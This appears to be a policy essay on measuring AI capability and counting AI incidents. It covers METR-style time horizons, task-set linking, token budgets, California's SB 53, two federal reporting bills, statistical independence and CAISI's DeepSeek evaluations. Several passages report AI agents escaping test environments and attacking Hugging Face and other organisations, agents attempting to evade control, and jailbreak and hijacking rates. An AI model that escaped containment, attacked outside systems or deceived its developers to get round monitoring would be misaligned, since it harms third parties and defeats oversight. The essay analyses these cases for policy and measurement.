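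Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He relies mainly on data from inside OpenAI, where the work is messier than in a benchmark. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support him on the level of capability:

| Research tasks at OpenAI | Agents' success in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
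| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half the time at tasks of two to four hours, which are far shorter than a working week. Success rates also varied with the kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run models.

Naam also says that real-world progress is much slower than the METR chart predicts, at least for the 80% horizon between June and October. The table supports this claim less well. By October agents did better on the longer tasks (35%) than they had on the shorter ones in March (23%), so the length of task they could do at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. That is fast, though it may still be slower than METR's estimate, which would mean nearly a fourfold increase over the same period.

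A statistics office could publish figures on real work next to its test scores, but it would have to get them from companies, which choose the tasks and often judge the results. People would also have to grade the tasks that require judgment, and they won't always agree. An official release that gave only a time horizon would be easier to produce but would mislead many readers about what AI can do in an ordinary workplace.

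### Joining old tests to new ones

Price statisticians deal with a similar problem when people stop buying some goods and start buying others. They price the old and new baskets for the same period, then use the overlap to join the two series. If the old index stood at 250 when the new one started at 100, they would multiply every later reading of the new index by 2.5.

Testers could join two sets of AI tasks in the same way. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours on the old tasks and five hours on the new ones. Testers would then multiply later results on the new tasks by 4/5. A newer model with a horizon of ten hours on the new tasks would enter the old series at eight hours.

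A new task set has to be linked to the old one before the old tasks stop giving reliable results for the newest models. Mythos Preview would be a poor choice for linking a new set to AISI's current one, because AISI doesn't have a reliable horizon for it. An older model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 would work better, and several models would be better still. A testing body would therefore have to prepare the replacement while the existing tasks still seemed fine, and pay to run both sets for a while.

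Joining also assumes that the ratio between the two sets is the same for every model. If the new set has more tasks that need judgment, and models improve more slowly at those, the ratio will change. Each join also adds some error. If each is typically off by 10% and the errors are independent, five joins together will typically be off by about 22% (√5 × 10%). That would be unacceptable for inflation, but the trend would still be clear for something that grows several times over in a year.

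A set of AI tasks stops measuring progress once there has been a lot of it, because scores have an upper limit. Prices have no such limit, so a basket of goods can keep measuring inflation even when inflation is high. Joining successive task sets into one series doesn't remove this problem, and the testing body might need a new set every year or even more often.

### Fixed conditions and hidden tasks

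AISI keeps its cyber results comparable by giving every model the same simple software and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In its simulated attacks on company networks, it allows up to 100 million. Results under the lower limit understate what models can do.

AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so a fixed limit does not understate all models equally. When AISI tested models on seven benchmarks, the number of tokens they needed rose with the time a human expert would take, and larger budgets raised success rates by as much as 25%, as The Decoder reported. A fixed limit therefore works partly like a limit on task length, and a series that uses one looks consistent but may increasingly understate progress at the frontier. AISI's *More compute, more capability* confirms that raising the limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

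Testing without a limit has no natural stopping point either. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the testers multiplied the computing power by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off, so the highest score would partly reflect how much the tester was willing to spend. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, also concluded that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do.

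METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a model's raw score is fine if spending more hardly changes it, but that the measure has to take the spending into account if the score changes a lot. An office could publish results at two or three budgets. It could also set the budgets in money, which would show how much capability a criminal or a small business could buy for £100. Falling prices would then count as progress, which is probably right for judging risk but less so for judging the models themselves.

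The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a "chained" consumer price index alongside its main one. The chained index takes better account of people switching between goods, but the Bureau later revises it, so people who need a stable figure can use the main index. An AI office could similarly publish a score under fixed conditions on schedule, and a best estimate of full capability later.

The software around a model is harder to hold constant than a token limit. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. Keeping the old software for years would handicap models designed for better software, but updating it would break the series unless testers ran old models again, which isn't always possible because companies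 withdraw them.

Keeping tasks hidden reduces the risk that models have seen the answers during training. AISI wrote its chemistry and biology questions privately partly for this reason. But outsiders can't check hidden tasks for mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. Private tasks might contain just as many errors, and far fewer people would be able to notice them.

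Tasks also do not stay entirely private, because AISI often accesses models through the developer's own systems, and the developer could in principle record the questions. One compromise would be to replace a fifth of the tasks every year and publish the ones removed. Outsiders could then check the old tasks, and the remaining four-fifths would help link one year's results to the next. Writing and checking new tasks every year would be a lot of work for as long as the series lasted.

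### Composite indices

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids relying on any single test. It uses a model much like the one in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, but gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = σ(αⱼ × (Cᵢ − Dⱼ))

Cᵢ is the capability of AI model *i*, Dⱼ is the difficulty of benchmark *j*, and αⱼ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The index can place every model on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests, as long as some have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one. When an old benchmark is no longer useful, a new one can replace it without a visible break in the series.

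The index in effect links many tests together, so a fault in one does less damage. But adding results can change the scores of models that came out years earlier, so an official version would need a published rule for revisions. The points also don't correspond to anything in the world, so a minister can't picture a five-point gain the way they can picture a task that takes a day.

The choice of tests still matters. In late 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were level on Epoch AI's index, but Astra was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's. That difference is small, but AISI's Trends Report shows a larger one. Open models were about four months behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index and up to eight months behind on METR's tasks. AISI suggested that developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily for well-known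 benchmarks, in which case an index built from those benchmarks would overstate their models' capability.

A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

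OpenAI has proposed a measure that needs no tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model has been trained to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

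Perplexity is easy to calculate, changes smoothly, and doesn't require timing experts for a week. But it depends on the text chosen for the test and on how a model divides text into tokens, so companies would need a common standard. It also leaves out everything a model gains from later training, which has become a large part of progress. A regulator worried about cyber attacks would learn very little from a fall in perplexity from 8 to 7.

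### Which models the series should cover

A series based on public models would miss models that companies haven't released. On 30 November 2026, AISI's leaders warned the prime minister that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, according to Inc. Russia. If the horizon doubles every four months, a four-month delay alone could mean that a company's internal model has twice the published horizon.

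Including internal models can also change the apparent trend, as it did in METR's study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump, at Mythos Preview. Adding the internal models made it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a single jump.

A series would also need to define "a model", because a model can change while keeping its name. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview and found it better at cyber attacks than the first. The later version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulated attack, on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In its Trends Report, AISI had dated models by their first release even when it tested later versions of some older ones. This made the older models look better than they were on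 release, which may have made progress look slower.

An office could avoid much of this by recording the exact version and test date, and by publishing results for released models on a fixed schedule. Internal models could go into a separate series, dated from when staff first used them. The office would need companies' cooperation or a legal power to test those models, and it might have to hold back the results until the models are released to avoid revealing a company's plans. It could then revise its earlier figures for the frontier, as statisticians revise growth figures when late tax returns arrive.

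## Whether incidents can be counted

An incident can be counted only after someone notices and reports it, whereas testers can measure capability at any time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies, so the quality of its data matters.

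### From incident to annual report

The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the reporting section of the law. The process has four steps:

1. A developer discovers a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models and has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
2. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.
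3. The Office reviews every report from a developer. Members of the public can also send reports, which the Office may review but doesn't have to.
4. From 1 January 2027, the Office produces a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous one.

The reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the form to ask how many organisations the incident affected or who discovered it. The Office could probably add these questions, and should do so early. Otherwise its staff will have to work out the answers from short descriptions that each company writes in its own way.

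The yearly report will group incidents by the year the Office reviewed them, which may not be the year they happened. A developer that discovers an incident on 20 December can report it as late as 4 January, which would put it in the following year's figures. A backlog of reviews could also make a year with many incidents appear to have few. Developers may amend their reports as they learn more, but the law has no rule for correcting a total the Office has already released.

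The Office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything another law prohibits it from revealing. A simple count would rarely reveal such information, though a breakdown by cause might. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't request them to check the total.

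The yearly report goes to the Legislature and the governor. The reporting section doesn't require the Office to publish it, but reports to a legislature usually become public. The Office and the state's Attorney General may also pass individual incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government.

California does not appear to have released a count ahead of the January deadline. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred only to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Many of those may never appear in the official figures, because the law covers few kinds of incident.

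### Why the Hugging Face intrusion did not count

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The attack became the year's best-known AI incident, but California said it did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

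The definition of a critical safety incident shows why. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, which contains the version for whistleblowers, lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
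- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the same four kinds of incident in its summary of the reporting duty, but omits property damage from the first.

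OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but loss of control doesn't count without a death or injury. The only kind of incident that might apply is deception. Agents that break out of a test environment get round their developer's controls, but they don't necessarily deceive anyone. Someone would also have to judge whether their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first, when it decides whether to file a report.

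The threshold is high partly for political reasons. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 was the compromise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The first yearly report could therefore omit the Hugging Face intrusion and might contain no incidents. A count of zero would be weak evidence of safety. Even if qualifying incidents happened independently at an average rate of three a year, a given year would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of having none. A zero would also mean only that developers had reported no incidents of these four kinds.

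California may soon change that definition. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and their November recommendations include expanding it. OpenAI also wants a stronger law, and has proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

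A wider definition would make the count more useful but would also raise it suddenly. If the first report had two incidents and the next had 30, many readers would assume that AI had become much more dangerous. The Office could prevent this misreading by counting incidents under both definitions for at least a year.

### Two federal bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover much more. Its four kinds of critical safety incident closely resemble California's, but weight theft and loss of control count even if they cause no harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that three of the four therefore require no harm. A separate House bill, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further.

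| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Introduced July 2026 | Introduced June 2026 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or injury | Always | Includes attempts to evade control |
| Incidents avoided by luck | No | No | Yes, if the risk was serious |
| Yearly totals | To the Legislature and governor | To Congress and the president | None required |

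The deadlines run from when the developer finds out. According to OpenAI's report on the intrusion, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not connect them to the attack until 20 July. If all three laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, 27 July under the AI Incident Reporting Act and 4 August under SB 53. These differences hardly matter for an annual statistic. Faster reports help officials respond, but they are more likely to contain mistakes, so statisticians would have more to revise.

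The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the intrusion as a loss of control, but its list of definitions doesn't include that term. An agent that attacks another company is an easy case. The term is harder to apply to an agent that reads a file it was told to leave alone and then stops when a monitor intervenes. If one company reports such cases and another doesn't, their figures won't be comparable.

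Starting in 2028, the bill would require an official in the Commerce Department to send Congress and the president a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The report would leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or a developer's methods for preventing risk. The provision doesn't require the report to be published. Other parts of the bill require officials to publish a register of large developers and any final emergency orders against them, so the bill could easily have required them to publish incident totals too.

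The bill would also displace the state laws. States could no longer impose new obligations on developers to report frontier AI incidents, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports, but those would use a different definition of an incident. If the bill took effect in 2027, California's series could end after a single edition, with no overlapping year to connect it to the federal one.

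The series could also shrink without this bill. SB 53 lets the Office accept federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, even if those rules don't require reports to California. A developer that chose to follow the federal rules could disappear from the state's count. But the immediate risk from Congress is small. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.

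Moran's bill poses a different problem for statistics because it combines events with discoveries. A developer would have to report a stolen model, but also a finding that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from his office, presents the bill as a way for the government to learn quickly when something goes wrong. Both kinds of report serve that purpose, but a combined total would not show how many events had occurred.

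The bill would also cover behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to get round its safeguards, which could happen very often. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 20,000 actions by its agents. If 1% of those were attempts to evade control, Anthropic alone would have to file about 200 reports. The Commerce Department could set guidelines on which attempts to report, but the count would then depend heavily on those guidelines.

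The Commerce Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about the reports, within 48 hours if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The bill exempts the reports from public disclosure and doesn't require anyone to publish totals.

### One incident, several regulators

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53 has no equivalent to that last category, so an AI system that illegally discriminated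 against thousands of people might cause a serious incident in Europe but not a critical safety incident in California.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the state laws and the EU's code of practice for developers don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. She doubts that "critical safety incident" will be easy to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring reports of cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of what companies had to report.

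Even if regulators all defined incidents the same way, adding up their totals could give the wrong number. A developer might have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the European Commission, so the sum could count it four times. Nobody could find these duplicates from anonymised totals. The regulators could give each incident a shared reference number and use it to remove duplicates before publishing. They could also record which legal definitions each incident met, and then produce a count under any of them.

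### What counts as one incident

The summer of 2026 shows how much depends on the unit. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped from their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations. Together with the Hugging Face intrusion, these cases could produce very different totals:

| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Companies whose models broke out | 2 |
| Outside organisations breached | 4 |
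| Agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 |

The last figure comes from METR, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems, so counting the developer as a victim would bring the number of organisations to five. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the intrusion and called it "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure of 80 is an allegation by one side in a lawsuit, and Bonta may be defining "incident" much more broadly than SB 53 does.

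Road safety statistics offer a sensible solution. Police record a crash that kills three people as one crash and three deaths. An AI office could count each chain of events with a single cause as one incident, and record separately how many organisations it affected. The Hugging Face attack would be one incident with one outside victim, however many agents took part. Anthropic's three breaches would be one incident if the same mistake led to all of them, or three if each had its own cause.

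The number of agents is useful for understanding an attack but unsuitable as the headline figure, because a developer could run the same attack with one agent or a thousand, depending on how it set up its software. Counting the reports companies file would be no better, because a company could make its record look cleaner by putting ten breaches in one report.

Test results need to stay out of the count because the number of actions recorded depends on how many times the test is run. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of one test, or about 16 for every 100 runs. If it had done 1,220 runs, it might have recorded about 190 actions, even though the model would be no more dangerous. Unlike for the other figures, the number of attempts is known, so AISI could repeat the test on a newer model and compare the rates.

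### Incidents that nobody reports

An incident can be left out of official figures because the developer never notices it, decides it doesn't qualify, or hides it. Even a leading company could well fail to notice one. Bonta alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem.

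Hiding an incident is risky because an employee might reveal it, and SB 53 protects employees who come forward if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents. The financial penalty is a weaker deterrent. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue, because the law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

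Lawsuits may also discourage companies from volunteering information. Bonta complained that OpenAI had not given details of dozens of other incidents, but if those fell outside SB 53, the law did not require OpenAI to report them. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and the state sued the company four months later. The state may well have been right to sue, but another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that their client should say as little as possible about its own incidents.

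Moran's bill tries to address this by barring prosecutors and regulators from using a company's report against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to deal with a danger. They could still act on evidence they found independently. The protection would probably encourage fuller reports, but it wouldn't spare a company embarrassment if its report leaked.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose developers report 20 incidents, journalists independently find 12, and eight appear on both lists. The journalists found 8/20, or 40%, of the incidents that developers reported. If they also found 40% of all incidents, the total would be 12/0.4, or 30. The formula is:

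N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 24 different incidents, so about six are missing from both.

This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. That is doubtful for AI, since a company may report an incident because a journalist has asked about it, and large incidents are more likely to reach both lists. Both problems would make the estimate too low, but it would still be useful as a rough minimum. The Office of Emergency Services could match the two lists privately, but outsiders couldn't do so with anonymised totals.

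### Rates, and why a rising count can be good news

A count also needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out. Suppose developers' agents complete 100 million tasks with ten incidents in one year, and 300 million tasks with 15 incidents the next. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from ten to five per 100 million tasks. A regulator needs the rate to decide whether safeguards are improving, while the count is what an emergency planner needs.

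SB 53's reporting form doesn't collect anything that could serve as a denominator, but companies have the data. Anthropic, for example, had to count its monitor's decisions to report that about one in 47,000 had been blocked. A law could require each developer to report the number of tasks or hours its agents had worked, although companies would first have to agree on what a task is. Hours would be easier to define but could mislead if faster models did more work per hour.

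Rates don't solve the problem of changes in reporting. The number of reported incidents is roughly the true number, multiplied by the share that developers detect, multiplied by the share of those that they report. This is what could happen if monitoring improved:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share detected | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those reported | 50% | 75% |
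| Published count | 10 | 30 |

The published count would triple even though the true number had fallen by a fifth. If companies instead reduced their monitoring to save money, the count would fall even if the true number had risen, and the press might report that AI was getting safer.

Severity can help tell these explanations apart. Severe incidents are harder to miss or hide, so a rise in them is stronger evidence of a real change than a rise in minor ones. The Office could also publish who discovered each incident. If outsiders discovered most incidents in the first year and developers discovered most in the second, better monitoring would be a likely reason for a higher count. The time between an incident and its discovery would help too. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, but the company didn't disclose them until the end of July.

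### Lessons from aviation and the press

Aviation has faced the same reluctance to report. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national AI incident hub modelled partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others can report problems in confidence. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration but, unlike the administration, can't penalise pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting a mistake.

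Croxton and colleagues wanted reporting to the AI hub to be voluntary. Companies, researchers and the public could report both incidents and hazards (situations likely to cause harm). The form would require as little information as possible but let people give more, and they could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Those who shared their reports might get faster or fuller access to everyone else's. The public would see some of the data, in less detail.

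Such a hub would be better at finding problems than at counting them. If pilots send in twice as many reports about a confusing runway sign, the sign may have become more confusing, or an airline may have reminded its pilots to report. Aviation's accident rates come from a separate system. American operators have to notify the government of accidents, investigators classify them, and statisticians divide the total by hours flown. AI would probably also need both mandatory reports for serious incidents and a confidential channel for near misses.

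Press-based databases don't depend on companies reporting incidents. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, mainly collect cases from the media. They can include the Hugging Face intrusion whether or not it meets SB 53's threshold. They also cover much more than frontier AI, including wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and trading algorithms that disrupt markets.

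The main weakness of incident counts based on media reports is that they miss incidents journalists don't know about. Croxton and colleagues thought media reports probably captured only a small fraction of incidents. They also criticised the OECD's system for lacking a proper way to classify types of incident. The counts also vary with journalists' interest in AI. After a famous incident, reporters are likely to look for similar ones, so the count can rise even if AI systems behave as before.

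Still, the press databases would be a useful check on the official figures. If they recorded ten serious frontier AI incidents in a year when California reported none, the Office would have to explain the difference. It might find that its definition was too narrow, or that companies hadn't reported everything they should have.

Croxton and colleagues estimated that their hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They wanted NIST to run it because NIST works closely with companies and doesn't enforce rules against them. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on a model. If that bill passed, NIST would no longer be as separate from the enforcer as NASA is from the aviation regulator, and companies might be less willing to confide in it.

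## What keeps a public body's numbers independent

People will trust official figures on AI only if they believe no minister or company had a say in them. Two sets of rules help official statistics earn that trust. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014, but they have no legal force. Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics is stronger because a 2007 law requires it and a regulator checks whether producers follow it. The current edition came out on 30 October 2025, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Refreshing the Code of Practice for Statistics*.

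### What each rule prevents

Under the UN's ten short, general principles, statistical offices should serve everyone impartially, choose their methods on professional grounds and explain where their figures come from. They may also speak up when somebody misuses their figures. The confidentiality principle would matter most to AI companies. An office may use data about an individual person or company only for statistics, so the data a developer submitted couldn't become evidence in an enforcement case.

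The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) turns similar ideas into instructions:

- **Release dates.** Producers publish a calendar for the next 12 months, give the exact date four weeks ahead where possible and explain any change. A minister then can't quietly hold back a bad figure until after an election.
- **Equal access.** Figures normally come out at 9.30am on a weekday, free to everyone. Without this rule, somebody with an early look at a capability score could trade shares in AI companies before the public saw it.
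- **Ministers' early sight.** Before the figures are final, only people who produce or check them, or need them for operational reasons, may see them. Separate legislation normally limits ministers to 24 hours with the final version. This leaves them little time to press for changes or to prepare a favourable story. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) went further in 2017 and ended ministers' early access to its own figures.
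- **Methods.** A chief statistician, rather than a minister, approves the methods and the timing. Producers explain the methods and warn users before changing them, which makes it hard to switch to a more flattering measure unnoticed.
- **Corrections.** Producers correct errors as soon as possible and state how large the change is, so they can't edit a published figure in silence.
- **Policy comment.** Ministers' statements stay out of the release, so readers can tell a finding from a politician's opinion of it. Producers must also challenge notable misuse of their figures.

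The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0*, the 2025 edition, also requires producers to publish a statement of how they comply and tells the heads of organisations to heed their analysts' independent advice.

The regulator's main weapon is publicity. It can remove a statistic's accreditation, and the producer then has to draw users' attention to the loss.

None of these rules guarantees a good figure. Nobody had interfered with the ONS's labour force survey estimates, but the ONS suspended them in October 2023 because too few people were answering the survey.

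### Whether AISI follows the rules

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Code defines official statistics broadly, as statistics that Crown bodies produce for the government, so it could arguably cover some of AISI's figures. But AISI doesn't present its Frontier AI Trends Report as official statistics, and the report meets only some of the rules:

| Rule | Does the Trends Report meet it? |
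|---|---|
| Release date announced in advance | No; AISI has given no date for a second edition |
| Equal access | Partly; anyone can read it free, but officials and AI companies had seen earlier results |
| Controlled early access | Unclear; AISI doesn't appear to have published a list of who saw it first |
| Published methods | Partly; AISI explains its scoring but leaves out model names and some methods |
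| Open corrections | Partly; AISI published its new doubling time next to the old one, but under no stated policy |
| No ministerial comment | Mostly; the government issued its own announcement separately |

AISI could get help from its parent department, DSIT, which already has a chief statistician, a release calendar and a policy that limits who can see figures early. DSIT also publishes lists of who gets early access, according to its compliance statement.

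AISI could label its cyber time horizon as "official statistics in development", a temporary category for figures that producers are still testing with users. It could also join the Office for Statistics Regulation's voluntary scheme for publishers of figures that aren't official statistics, which Epoch AI or METR might find useful too. Members are encouraged to publish a statement of how they apply the Code's principles. Joining would require little of AISI, but a government could still delay an awkward report without breaking any law.

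### The DeepSeek evaluation and the Commerce Secretary

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. These were the main results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
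- With a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
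- One American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model, for similar performance.

The second paragraph of the announcement is a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's wording was much more careful. It called the results preliminary and said its measurements had known methodological limitations, as MeriTalk reported. It also said that including a model in the report did not imply that it was better than any other, either on a specific task or in general. These caveats are hard to reconcile with "dominates". Readers of the announcement saw Lutnick's view before the findings, which the British rule on policy comment prevents.

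In late 2024, CAISI, then under its old name, published joint tests with AISI of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. President Trump's AI Action Plan later directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, so the political influence began before it tested them. Elected politicians may reasonably decide what a government studies, but a body that publishes full evaluations mainly of foreign models will give the public a lopsided picture, even if every number is right.

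MeriTalk's coverage added a small error by saying that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than the American one. If the American model cost 35% less, DeepSeek's cost about 54% more (1/0.65). A statistics office would be expected to correct a notable mistake like this, even when the true figure suited the government better.

There is no sign that anybody altered CAISI's results, and some of its later findings were awkward for the American side. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July 2026 it found that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The scientists seem to have reported what they measured, though politicians influenced what they studied and how the results were presented.

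### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Several news organisations reported the removal, but the motive is less certain. Some unnamed officials linked the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, where Burns used to work.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let government scientists test new models before release. The announcement disappeared from the government website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) is good evidence for the deletion, because Reuters checked the website itself. The claim that the White House ordered the deletion comes from unnamed people.

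The best-known part of the story also comes from unnamed people. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal broke the news in an article that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in the part of her reply that the Journal printed.

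The order, which Trump had signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Its supporters wanted testing to focus more on security, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview can carry out cyber attacks. That is a serious reason to withhold some findings but a weaker one for stopping every report, since CAISI could have published its overall scores and kept the dangerous details secret.

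The halt was either temporary or partial, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 both came out in July.

The GLM-5.2 report, though, has no section on censorship and propaganda, which CAISI had tested for in earlier Chinese models. NIST reported, for example, that the model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Officials may have ordered the change, or CAISI may have lacked the time or staff to run the test. A statistics office would have had to tell users that it was dropping the measure and explain why.

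In a letter of 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators asked how the administration was deciding to restrict access to advanced models. The government had reportedly finished its testing framework by then but had not said publicly what was in it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

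Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the removals, the deleted web page and the block on reports. Khanna, a Democrat, cited public reporting that the White House had also ousted Burns's successor, Chris Fall, but the Associated Press reported that Fall had resigned. The official record doesn't show which account is right.

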